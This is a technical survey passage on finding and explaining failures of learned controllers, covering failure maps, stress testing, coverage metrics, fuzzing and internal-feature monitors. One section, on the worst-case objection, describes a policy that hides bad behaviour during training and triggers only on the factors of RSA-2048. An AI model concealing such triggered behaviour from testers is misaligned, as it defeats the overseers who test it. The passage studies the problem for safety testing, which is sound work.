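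### Pictures of states the controller fears

Some mistakes are easier to see than to put into a rule. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, generated images of situations that a controller rates as good, bad or critical. They trained an image generator on 10,000 frames from the controller's runs. An optimiser then adjusted the generator's internal settings until the controller gave the image the desired rating, such as a low expected reward.

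The generator has to preserve the details that matter to the controller. An ordinary generator blurs the ball in the video game Pong because the ball covers so few pixels. The researchers therefore gave extra weight to the parts of each frame that most affected the controller, and penalised the generator if the controller responded differently to the copy than to the original. The controller scored 14 points at Pong when playing from these copies, the same as with real frames, but −8 with copies from an ordinary generator. In another game, Q\*bert, even the improved copies halved the score, so the generator was still losing something important.

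In the game Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The researchers generated images in which the controller strongly favoured each action. Many of the images for "up" showed very low oxygen, as one would expect, but so did many of the images for every other action. This suggested that the controller hadn't learned to surface when oxygen was low. The researchers then watched it play several times and found that suffocation was the main cause of death.

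The researchers also trained a driving policy in a simulator where pedestrians crossed carefully. Images with a low expected reward showed other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected the policy didn't recognise this danger. When they moved it to a simulator with distracted pedestrians, it ran people over.

Unlike a list of crashes, these images show what the controller expects, so they can reveal a danger that it doesn't recognise. But someone has to notice that the danger is missing from the images, and it may be missing for another reason. The generator had learned from frames with careful pedestrians, so it may have been unable to draw an imminent collision. Only the trial in the second simulator confirmed the weakness. It also pointed to the likely cause, which was that the policy had had little chance to learn what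 happens when a pedestrian steps out in front of the car.

### Rules about impossible tests

A rule may predict failure perfectly because it describes inputs that make the test impossible to pass. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, call a failure spurious if it comes from an invalid or unrealistic input. They tested whether an aircraft autopilot, which was not a learned controller, could reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds. One rule they learned predicts failure if the pilot keeps the nose pointing well down and the throttle almost closed for the first 300 seconds. According to the aircraft's handbook, it can't climb under those conditions.

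The researchers selected rules under which every recorded test failed and compared them with the handbook. Of 56 such rules for the autopilot, 47 described spurious failures. The other nine might have described real faults, but they couldn't tell without more expertise. So a rule that always predicts failure correctly is a reason to check whether the test was fair. The same caution applies to Corso and Kochenderfer's formulas, although the car in their turn-signal example could have avoided the crash by waiting.

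Engineers can still use rules about spurious failures to block dangerous commands or to keep later searches away from tests that no system could pass. In a second system, which manages internet traffic, one rule gave a combined limit for three classes of traffic. An expert with more than 25 years of experience agreed that failures beyond that limit were to be expected, but said he couldn't have worked out the rule from his existing tests.

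Jodat and colleagues also recommend judging a search by the accuracy and usefulness of the rules it leads to rather than by the number of failures it finds, because small changes to one failing input can produce many more failures with the same cause. The rules from their method were only 2 to 14 percentage points more accurate than those from the alternatives, a much smaller lead than it had in the number of failures found.

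### Revising rules with a language model

Learned rules often contradict some test results, and researchers have begun to use language models to correct the rules. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) starts with a rule that genetic programming had learned for a lane-keeping system in a driving simulator. The rule was meant to describe when the car stays in its lane, but it was inconsistent with 27 of 198 simulated runs.

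When an outcome disagrees with a rule, the method searches for the smallest change in the inputs that makes the outcome match. It then gives a language model the original and changed cases, along with a grammar of permitted symbols and structure, and prompts it for a small revision to the rule. The method checks the new rule against the recorded runs and the other rules, and prompts the model again if it finds a conflict.

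Each of the eight language models tested produced a rule that agreed with all 198 runs. The same runs had guided the revisions, so this agreement doesn't show that the rules would hold for new runs. Some models had added limits that the system's stated operating conditions didn't support, such as changing "greater than 0" to "between 0 and 8". Such a limit can make a rule look more cautious when it only fits the rule more closely to the recorded runs.

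A clear explanation did not indicate a good rule. Experts gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the top score for its explanation but judged only 20% of the conditions in its rule valid. They gave GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode a low score for its explanation but judged all its conditions valid. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but this is another reason not to judge a description by how convincing it sounds.

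A revision can fit the data and still make no sense, as happens in an example that Gaaloul and colleagues use to illustrate the method. Under the original rule, a car is safe if the vehicle ahead is less than 5 units away. The car fails in a run at a distance of 4.2 and passes in one at 4.0, so the language model lowers the limit to 4.1. The revised rule agrees with both runs, but it implies that following more closely is safer. Runs at distances of 1 or 10 units would probably expose the error, but the method checks a revision only against existing runs.

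## Mapping failure regions and testing the explanation

A rule fitted to existing runs can be wrong about the situations between them. If a few numbers describe the state of a system, testers can instead compute what happens from every point on a grid of states and map the failures. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, drew such maps for controllers that steer by camera.

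A colour image in the first test contains 216,000 numbers, far too many to search directly. But if the runway, weather and time of day stay fixed, the plane's state (its position and heading) determines what the camera sees. A simulator can render the image for each state and pass it to the controller, so the search only has to cover the states.

### Working backwards from failure

The aim is to find every state from which the system will end up failing, including states where nothing has gone wrong yet. Researchers call this set the backward reachable tube. Let O be the set of unsafe states, such as positions off the runway, and let ζ_s(τ) be the state that the system reaches τ seconds after starting from s under the controller. For a time limit T, the tube is

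$$\mathcal{B} = \{\, s : \zeta_s(\tau) \in \mathcal{O} \ \text{ for some } \tau \in [0,T] \,\}$$

A tester could check each state by running a full episode from it, but would then have to render much the same views again and again. Chakraborty and Bansal query the controller only once at each grid point and record how the system would move from there. They then compute V(s), the lowest margin that the system will reach from s. In discrete time steps, the calculation is

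$$V(s) = \min\{\, l(s),\ V(s') \,\}$$

where l(s) is the margin in state s and s′ is the state that follows it. Suppose a plane is 4 metres inside the safe area, and the calculation has already given the next state a value of −1 because the plane goes on to leave the runway. The current state then gets the smaller of 4 and −1, which is −1. Repeating this step spreads negative values backwards from the unsafe states. The tube consists of all states with a value of zero or less. The study solves a continuous-time version of this rule, a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, on the grid.

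### A runway marking taken for the centreline

In the first test, a simulated Cessna taxied at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. A neural network used each image to estimate the plane's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a hand-written formula turned these estimates into a steering command. The plane failed if it strayed 10 metres or more from the centreline. The grid had 1,030,301 points, with 101 values each for sideways position, distance along the runway and heading.

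Chakraborty and Bansal also computed the tube for a plane whose network always gave correct estimates. Even with correct estimates, a plane that starts near the edge and points outwards may leave the runway, so the network's errors account only for the states that the real tube adds. Many of these lay near the edges of the runway, where a plane pointing away from the centre sees little of it. Training data may also contribute. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that a taxiing network was most accurate on the centreline, and attributes this to training mainly on planes following it. The tube was also larger to the right of the centreline than to the left, because the camera on the right wing sees less of the runway from there.

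The map showed an unusually large failure region about 110 metres along the runway, for planes that started on the right and pointed to one side. Chakraborty and Bansal ran an episode from one state in this region and looked at the camera images. The plane had steered towards a marking at the side of the runway, which suggested that the network had mistaken it for the centreline. When they covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the plane taxied correctly from the same start.

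The map for 9 p.m. provided another check. This failure region was smaller at night, when the marking was hard to see, even though cameras usually work worse in the dark. The researchers took the night image at one state and varied only the brightness of the marking. The dimmer the marking, the smaller the error in the network's estimate of sideways position. Near the left edge, the failure region was larger at night because the real centreline was hardly visible to the network.

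The patch and the dimming are good evidence that the marking caused the failure in the state the researchers tested, but they don't show how much of the failure region the marking accounts for. The researchers could have found that out by recomputing the whole map with the marking covered.

### What a complete map costs

The taxiing map took about 6.5 hours to produce. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that running an episode from every grid point would have taken 67.5 days, at 6 seconds per episode. They put the number of episodes at about 100,000, which is probably a slip, because 100,000 episodes would take only 7 days, while 67.5 days is enough for 972,000, close to the number of grid points. Producing the map was about 250 times faster than simulating the full grid and about 25 times faster than running 100,000 episodes.

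Random search needed 145 simulations on average to find the marking failure once, which takes less than 15 minutes at 6 seconds per simulation. It would have found this failure about 27 times in the time it took to compute the map, so random search was the faster way to get a first example. The map's advantage is that it shows neighbouring failures as one region at one place on the runway, whereas a tester with a list of crashes would have to notice that those 27 belonged together.

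Computing time also grows quickly with the number of quantities that describe the state. In the second test, a wheeled robot drove through an office, and its state had five quantities: two position coordinates, heading, speed and rate of turn. The grid had 24 million points and the map took 6.5 days, nearly all of it spent rendering images and running the network. A sixth quantity with only 21 values would raise that to more than four months. Any change in the lighting or furniture would require new images.

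The researchers mapped the states from which this robot reached its goal without a collision, and treated the rest as unsafe. The robot often hit table corners and chair legs when it started close to them. It also tried to pass through gaps that were too narrow, and ran into a glass door that the floor was visible through. In one place it steered into a plain wall when it only had to go straight.

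To learn why the network failed at this wall and not at others, the researchers recoloured the wall to match a different one. The network then directed the robot towards open floor. Colour therefore affected the decision, but one recoloured wall in one scene doesn't show which colours are dangerous. The researchers wrote only that the network "somehow assumed the original wall to be traversable". To test whether a blocked view caused the chair collisions, they started the robot further away, where it could see more free floor, and it reached the goal. This test is weaker because the greater distance also gave the robot more room to turn.

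### Shadows, intersections and gaps in a line

Testers can sometimes find causes like these without a complete map. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, studied TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing. Boeing didn't tell the testers at Berkeley which images it had used to train the network, so they had no hint of where the network might be weak.

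The testers randomly varied the plane's position and heading, the time of day, the clouds and the rain across more than 4,000 runs. The plane had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It succeeded in only 55% of runs. Fremont and colleagues write that this result revealed a problem but "did not explain why".

The testers narrowed down the possible causes by plotting the results against each condition. The plane did badly in the early morning, and it veered off about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the painted lines. It also did badly on clear afternoons, when the view is bright. The testers compared the images and noticed that the plane's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and was much fainter under cloud. They repeated the clear-weather runs with shadows switched off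 in the simulator, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

They also replaced the network's estimates with the plane's true position and heading. The plane then succeeded in every failure case they had found, so the fault lay in the network and not in the steering formula. This swap is possible only because the system estimates position in a separate step, which a vision-language-action model does not have.

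Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions of the network, each on the same number of images as the original.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random mix of all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Conditions spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images from the intersection and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

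The last version improved at the intersection but got worse along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers continued training the second version with 20% more images. Success fell from 82% to 73% when the extra images all showed the intersection, but rose to 85% when they covered all conditions. Knowing where the network failed was therefore not enough to choose the right training data.

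In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer let the adversary alter the images that their small network used to steer a plane. Each image was 8 by 16 grey pixels. In all 400 ordinary simulations, the plane was within about a metre of the centreline after 20 seconds.

At each step, the adversary chose only a direction and the largest change allowed to any pixel, because choosing all 128 pixel changes would have made the search far too large. A verification tool then computed the altered image that would turn the plane most strongly in that direction. The adversary could force the plane off the taxiway when it could change each pixel by up to 2.8% of the brightness range, but not when the limit was 2.7%. Random changes were much weaker. Even with a limit of 3.5% and the most effective of 5,000 random changes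 applied at each step, the plane never strayed more than 5 metres.

In one failure, the plane turned right and then swung left across the centreline, passing through the gap between two painted dashes. Julian and colleagues suspected that the network was easier to mislead in the gaps. The steering changes offer little support for this, since they were about 0.19 in the gap and 0.18 at the start of the run. The researchers got better evidence by replaying the adversary's strategy from different points along the taxiway. Only the planes that crossed between dashes reached the edge. The adversary also darkened the lines at the taxiway's edges in the images, which suggests that the network relies on them, but the researchers didn't test those lines separately.

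### Three levels of understanding

These studies show that understanding a controller's failures can mean being able to predict where it fails, knowing which feature of the input causes the failure, or knowing how the network computes a wrong action from that feature.

A failure map predicts where a controller will fail, as STARLA's rules did. By covering the marking and switching off the shadow, researchers identified causes in the input. None of the taxiing studies examined the network's internal computation, so they don't show what it responds to in the marking, which might be its colour, angle or length. An engineer would therefore have to test markings at other airports to find out which ones cause errors. Researchers also know that looped groups trigger KataGo's failures, but not what computation produces them.

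Chakraborty and Bansal's case for maps doesn't depend on knowing the computation. They argue that a network's errors matter only if they lead the whole system into danger. The same misjudgement can wreck a fast drone near a wall and do no harm in an empty hallway, and someone who studied the network alone couldn't tell these cases apart. They also say that slices of the map sort failures into intuitive groups, make it easy to compare day with night, and show engineers where to collect more training data. They acknowledge that people still had to analyse the failures by hand. The map gave the position and size of the region at 110 metres, but a person had to look at the images and think of the marking as an explanation.

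Interpretability researchers object that behaviour alone doesn't show why a controller failed. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, give the example of a gripper that closes short of a bowl. The policy may have misjudged where the bowl was, or located it correctly but closed the gripper too early. The two mistakes look the same on video but may need different repairs.

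### Reading a policy's internal features

Ahmed and colleagues try to distinguish such cases with a method called MIND. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that breaks the policy's internal activations into simpler parts. If h is the list of values in one layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i$$

where b is a constant, each u_i is a fixed pattern called a feature, and α_i is how strongly that feature is active. In the policy OpenVLA, the chosen layer has 4,096 values, and the autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which only about 50 are active at once.

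MIND then names features after facts from a fixed list, such as "gripper closing next" or "bowl grasped". A feature gets a name if the fact is true at least 90% of the time the feature is active, and the name must pass the same test on new episodes. While the robot works, a monitor compares the named features with their usual pattern in successful episodes. If it raises an alarm, it lists the features that contributed most, and a language model turns the list into a short note. In the gripper example, if "closing next" were active while "near the bowl" was inactive, the diagnosis would be that the gripper is closing too early.

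A feature's name shows only that the feature and a fact occur together. To test whether a feature affects the policy's actions, the researchers fixed it at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while the robot moved, a technique called steering. For 12 of 14 movements by OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Steering with other features had little effect.

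On π0.5, the same test gave the opposite of what a feature's name suggested. Raising a feature named for movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while raising random features gave 48%. Other patterns that predicted the same movement were also inverted, so Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the inversion comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions, not from an error in the name.

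MIND detects failures well in simulation. It caught 99% of π0.5's failures and raised false alarms in 3% of its successful episodes. On a physical robot, the main version of MIND was not clearly better than chance. The researchers attribute this to operators stopping failed attempts after about two seconds.

Its diagnoses were much less reliable than its alarms. The note named the right type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a simple rule using the same record got 16 right. On the physical robot, the note was right for 3 of the 8 scorable failures in one task. The researchers blame the list of facts, which covers too few stages of a task to separate the types. A feature can also be named after a fact even if it is active in only 5% of the moments when that fact is true, so an inactive "near the bowl" feature is weak evidence that the policy hadn't represented the bowl as near.

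The steering experiments also tested only whether features affect the robot's movements, which doesn't show why an episode failed. To test the diagnosis that the gripper closed too early, the researchers would have to suppress the closing feature in the failed episode and see whether the robot then grasped the bowl. This would be similar to covering the runway marking, except that it would change the controller's internal features instead of its input.

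### Do people understand a policy better after seeing its failures?

A failure map or a diagnosis is useful only if people can draw correct conclusions from it. Kellin Pelrine drew correct conclusions about KataGo, but participants in Gajcin and Dusparic's study showed no measurable benefit. Experiments with other displays have had mixed results.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, argue that people don't need to know what a policy does everywhere, because in most situations the choice of action hardly matters. They propose showing only the critical states, in which the policy expects a random action to be much worse than the best one:

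$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

Q(s,a) is the Q-value, or expected reward, of action a in state s. |𝒜| is the number of actions, and t is a chosen threshold. If three actions have expected rewards of 10, 1 and 1, the difference between the highest and the average is 6. If the rewards are 10, 9 and 8, the difference is 1, and the state is much less critical.

Huang and colleagues first showed 72 people sets of supposed critical states from the game Pong. Each set had at most one planted error. People trusted the policy less when it made a wrong move, but their ratings didn't change significantly when the set left out a critical state or included a harmless one. The result for omitted states is a concern because a danger that the policy doesn't recognise will show up only as an omission, like the missing pedestrians in the images that Rupprecht and colleagues generated.

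In a second study, 60 people judged two driving policies, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. For each policy, they saw either ten critical states, a minute of driving, or the policy's actions in random states. They rated how likely they would be to take control in particular situations. Only the group that saw critical states was significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. This group also trusted the worse policy less, but that difference was not significant. It was less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy, so seeing critical states raised trust in both policies as well as helping people tell them apart.

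Comparisons can also help people notice that a policy has got worse. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people correct the moves of a program in a simple grid game. After each of five rounds, an algorithm offered a replacement policy that best matched the corrections, and most participants had to accept or reject it. Some saw the old and new policies play on the board where they had just made corrections, while others saw them play on the board where the policies' scores differed most.

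When the new policy was worse on average over 18 boards, people who had seen the board with the largest difference chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 42% for those who had seen the familiar board. When people judged whether a helpful update had improved play on the familiar board, those who had seen that board were right 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the other group. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so satisfaction was a poor guide to which display worked. The task tested whether people could recognise the better policy and did not require them to explain why it was better.

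In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify why a robot had failed. In a randomised trial, 70 people watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee in four scenarios. In each, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object, and participants had to choose the right object and change from 16 combinations. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. One group also saw generated images of what the world should have looked like for the robot to act correctly, and the researchers report that these images significantly improved understanding. They had deliberately trained the robot to work only in an unchanged room, so comparing the real and expected scenes pointed fairly directly to the answer. A controller that fails for a less visible reason would be a harder test of this kind of explanation.

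Studies of how people predict a policy's behaviour also suggest that the type of explanation matters. In *RACCER* (2023), people predicted an agent's actions in new situations significantly better after seeing one kind of counterfactual example than after another. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) divided 124 people into four groups to learn about an agent in a strategy game. The groups saw either a display of what the agent attended to, bars showing the rewards it expected, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

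Groups of failures can mislead people too. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with a network that detects objects in photographs, rather than a controller. They used two algorithms to sort its errors into groups of similar images and asked 15 people to describe what each group had in common. The researchers then collected new images that fitted each description and measured whether the network did worse on them.

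People's descriptions were right more often for the sorted groups than for random collections of errors. But descriptions that fitted more of the images in a group were no more likely to be right. A group may consist mostly of snowy scenes even though the network generally handles snow well, perhaps because something else those scenes share causes the errors. People also often described the same group differently. An "intuitive" region on a failure map can mislead in the same way, so the patch over the runway marking was stronger evidence for the explanation than the shape of the region.

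Formulas may be no easier to use than pictures. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people rules in signal temporal logic for a robot playing capture the flag. For each rule, they decided whether every plan that obeyed it would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey it. They were right 45% of the time, when guessing would give about 33%. When a rule allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right, usually because they approved rules too readily. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference.

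These rules contained 17 to 49 symbols, so the result may not apply to a formula as short as "the oncoming car accelerates hard for two steps". People who knew formal logic did somewhat better but were especially prone to overconfidence. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed such formulas were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

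## What search can miss and what proof can add

A team that attacks a controller for a month without making it fail has learned something, but how much depends on which failures the attack could have found. Let F be the set of situations in which the controller really fails, X the disturbance space, V the part of X that the optimiser tried, and C the set of situations that the failure test counts as failures. The search reports a situation only if it belongs to F, V and C, so it can miss a failure in three ways.

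- The adversary can't produce the failure, because it lies outside X. Shi and colleagues created such a gap on purpose when they let an adversary push a walking robot to one side only.
- The adversary could have produced the failure, but the optimiser never tried it, so it lies in X but outside V. Two of the adversaries that Shi and colleagues trained settled without toppling a robot that three others toppled.
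- The adversary produced the failure but the failure test didn't count it, so it lies in V but outside C.

Testers often narrow what counts as a failure, for good reasons. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completed the task from the same start. This rule excludes impossible tests, but it also excludes every failure that the two policies share. Independently trained Go programs all misjudged looped groups, so applying this rule to Go could have hidden the best-known failure in the field.

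### The worst-case objection and the replies to it

Researchers who study how to train AI systems for situations where one failure could be catastrophic have made the objection most forcefully. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find a controller's Nth failure. A day of searching then finds 16 failures, and a year finds 24. If a million copies of the controller are used for ten years, and use turns up failures at the same rate per second as the search did, 48 will appear. Testers who searched for a year and fixed every failure they found would still have missed the other 24.

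A second argument is that more computing power would not, in practice, uncover some failures. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has made public. A policy could behave well except when its input contains those primes. Checking an input for them takes one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce such an input. The example is contrived, and was meant to illustrate a system that deliberately hides its bad behaviour during training. But ordinary controllers with no intent to deceive can also fail under conditions that are easy to recognise and hard to produce. For example, a policy might fail because of some quality of real camera images that a simulator can't render.

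One reply is to make the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a situation instead of producing it. If α is a description, such as "the image contains the factors of RSA-2048", then

$$P(\text{failure}) \ \geq\ \max_{\alpha}\ P(\alpha)\,P(\text{failure}\mid\alpha)$$

We used this same inequality to conclude that the turn-signal failure mattered more than the hard-acceleration one. In that case, the researchers could simulate cars that matched the description. Nobody can construct the situation considered here, so someone has to judge how the controller would act in it, which requires understanding its internal computation far better than current methods allow.

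Another reply gives up the demand to find every failure. If situations in use arise at the same frequencies as in testing, a clean test record already limits the risk. Suppose we begin by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n test episodes without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next m episodes is

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After 10,000 clean tests, the estimated chance of at least one failure is 9% in the next 1,000 episodes and 50% in the next 10,000. Relying on clean tests works for a controller that will run for fewer episodes than it was tested on, but not for a million copies in use for years, or for conditions that the tests left out.

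The objection therefore still holds in a limited form. Search can reduce the number of failures, and a more powerful adversary can reduce it further. But even if a search had found every failure, testers couldn't tell from the search that none remained.

### Measuring how much of the space a search has covered

Testers who want such a sign often measure coverage, which is how fully their tests fill the disturbance space. Corso and colleagues describe several ways to measure it. Suppose an adversary chooses the speed of a single gust, from 0 to 10 metres per second, and testers have tried 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

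Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball that fits in the space without touching a test, or equivalently the greatest distance from any point to its nearest test. Here it is 5, the distance from a gust of 10 to the nearest one tried. To get a figure between 0 and 1, testers can lay a grid of n points with spacing δ over the space and compute

$$C_{\text{disp}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\min(d_j,\delta)}{n}$$

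where d_j is the distance from grid point j to the nearest test. With grid points at every whole number, six of the 11 have a test on them and five are at least one step away, so coverage is 6/11, or 55%.

Star discrepancy measures how unevenly the tests are spread. It is the largest difference, over all box-shaped regions, between a region's share of the tests and its share of the space. In the example, all the tests fall in the lower half of the range, so the discrepancy is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Coverage is 1 minus the discrepancy, so it is also 0.5.

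Both figures depend on choices that have nothing to do with the controller. Grid coverage reaches 100% once every grid point has been tested, even if the controller fails in a narrow region between two points. For instance, the two-legged robot Cassie veered off a platform only when the platform was one particular width.

As the number of variables grows, a finer grid soon has too many cases to test. Ten values for each of 100 disturbance variables give 10¹⁰⁰ cases. A computer that had run a million episodes a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10²⁴ of them. In the driving tests of Kang and colleagues, the search could alter 63 numbers and could run roughly 2,000 tests in 12 hours. Even with only two possible values for each number, there would be about 9 × 10¹⁸ combinations.

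Spreading the tests evenly doesn't solve this, because most of a high-dimensional space lies near its edges. With 100 variables, the region where every variable is within the middle 90% of its range holds only 0.003% of the volume. An evenly spread sample would consist almost entirely of cases in which at least one variable is near an extreme, and a robot rarely encounters such cases in ordinary use.

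Testers can instead measure coverage of the states that the system passes through, which usually involves fewer variables. But some states are unreachable whatever the adversary does. If most are, coverage will stay low, and a tester waiting for 95% would never stop. Corso and colleagues describe tracking growth, the increase in coverage per added test, and stopping when it becomes small. But growth also becomes small when an optimiser is stuck in one part of the state space, so a tester using this rule can't distinguish a finished search from a stalled one.

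A tester can't tell from any of these figures that the space itself is too small. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, for example, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) tested a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. Each test was defined by two numbers, the sideways and vertical parts of the initial push. They covered this space almost completely with 4 million evenly spaced tests, with values about one unit apart on a range of 2,000. But they kept the shape of the ground fixed, so the results don't show how the policy lands on any other terrain. A report of 99% coverage would be accurate for this space but could mislead anyone who planned to land somewhere else.

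### Guided search against random search

Coverage can also guide a search, on the theory that unknown failures lie in unfamiliar behaviour. One example is MDPFuzz, a fuzzer (a program that automatically generates large numbers of test inputs) that Pang and colleagues introduced in 2022. It keeps a pool of starting conditions, picks one, alters it slightly and runs an episode. It adds the altered start to the pool if the controller earned a lower reward than before, or if the sequence of states is unfamiliar according to a statistical model. Pang and colleagues reported that the test for unfamiliarity helped find more failures.

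Mazouni and Gotlieb tried to reproduce this result and found serious bugs in the original program, MDPFuzz. In one task, it stored the final states of episodes in the pool instead of the starting states. In another, about 20% of its alterations changed nothing. With the bugs fixed, a simpler version that ignored unfamiliarity found more failures in three of the four original tasks. They then rewrote both versions from scratch and gave each 5,000 tests in seven tasks. The simpler version found at least as many failures in all seven, including 175% more in aircraft collision avoidance and 33% more in driving. Outside the driving task, MDPFuzz spent more time computing coverage than running the controller.

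Both versions beat random testing in six of the seven tasks. The exception was the spacecraft, whose policy had the lowest failure rate, about 0.5%. The map of 4 million tests showed that its failures were bunched together, which should have given a guided search something to follow and a better optimiser an advantage. The adversary could have produced these failures but mostly didn't, even though the space had only two variables.

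In 2026, Kang and colleagues ran a broader comparison of five guided methods and random testing, giving each method 12 hours per task. They used a version of MDPFuzz updated to take account of the replication. The table gives averages over five runs for a simulated two-legged robot and car. The last column shows how many groups an algorithm found when it sorted the car's crashes by how they unfolded.

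| Method | Robot: tests run | Robot: failures | Car: failures | Car: groups of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 444,764 | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |

Random testing beat four of the five guided methods on the robot because it spends no time choosing tests. QDFuzz, which searches for both severity and variety, succeeded on 5.6% of its tests, against 1.8% for random testing, but ran fewer than a third as many. It would compare better in a slow simulator or on a physical robot, where each test takes longer.

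The car results show more about what a search can miss. MDPFuzz found almost twice as many crashes as random testing, but its crashes fell into two groups, while those from random testing fell into about six. A tester who judged the methods by their failure counts would have chosen the one that found the least variety. These figures are rough, since MDPFuzz's count varied widely between runs and the number of groups depends on the sorting algorithm. Two crashes also counted as different if either the start or the path differed, so the total of 11,945 failures is not a count of distinct faults. These policies failed in 1.6% and 7.2% of random episodes, much more often than the rare failures Uesato and colleagues designed their predictor for.

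The starting conditions that led to crashes hardly overlapped between methods, and Kang and colleagues conclude that no single method covers all the blind spots. They also trained monitors on the crashes found by one method to recognise crashes in advance, and these monitors usually scored above 95% on crashes found by other methods. Many of the crashes must therefore have shared features, so the low overlap in starting conditions overstates how different the underlying failures are.

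### Estimating what nobody has found

The overlap between two searches can be used to estimate how many failure modes both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. Suppose one search finds 40 failure modes, another finds 50, and 20 appear in both lists. The second search found half of the first one's modes, so it probably found about half of all modes, which puts the total near 100. The two searches have found 70 between them, leaving about 30 that neither found. This works only if finding a mode in one search doesn't change the chance of finding it in the other. If both searches tend to find the same easy modes, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

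Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought a larger set of ecological methods to software testing. Each test input corresponds to an animal, and its species is whatever the tester wants to discover, such as a path through the program or a type of bug. The main idea is that species seen only once or twice carry information about species not yet seen. If f₁ species have appeared exactly once and f₂ exactly twice in n tests, standard estimates are

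$$U \approx \frac{f_1}{n}, \qquad \text{undiscovered species} \gtrsim \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

where U is the chance that the next test shows a new species. Suppose a tester runs 100,000 random episodes and sorts them by type of behaviour, with 20 types seen once and 10 seen twice. The chance that the next episode shows something new is about 0.0002, and at least 20 or so types remain undiscovered.

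*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that U is also an upper bound on the chance of an error if none has appeared so far, because the first error would be a new species. For random episodes this adds little, since the 3/n rule gives a smaller upper bound, 0.00003. The estimate is more useful as a warning against stopping while new types of behaviour still appear every few thousand episodes.

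Böhme tested the estimates on six security-critical programs, running a popular fuzzer for a total of 8.2 months, and found them reasonably accurate. That was encouraging because the fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier successes, whereas the estimates are derived for independent draws. But his hypothesis concerns undiscovered species "within the fuzzer's search space". The method cannot reveal regions that the sampler never enters, and neither can importance sampling when its support condition fails.

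A strongly guided adversary makes the problem worse. If an adversary beat KataGo in 1,000 games, always by capturing a looped group, the estimated chance of a new type of failure would be zero, because no type occurred exactly once. Yet Tseng and colleagues later trained an adversary that won by an unrelated method, the "gift attack". The estimate would have been right about what the first adversary was likely to do next, but that depends more on the adversary than on KataGo.

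The estimates need testing on cases with known answers. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes artificial programs whose reachable parts are known in advance. Where the total is unknown, *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) substitutes the combined findings of all the fuzzers in a comparison. It accepts that this is biased but argues that the bias is the same for every fuzzer, so the ranking still holds. That is enough to choose between fuzzers, but the calculation leaves out any bug that all of them miss.

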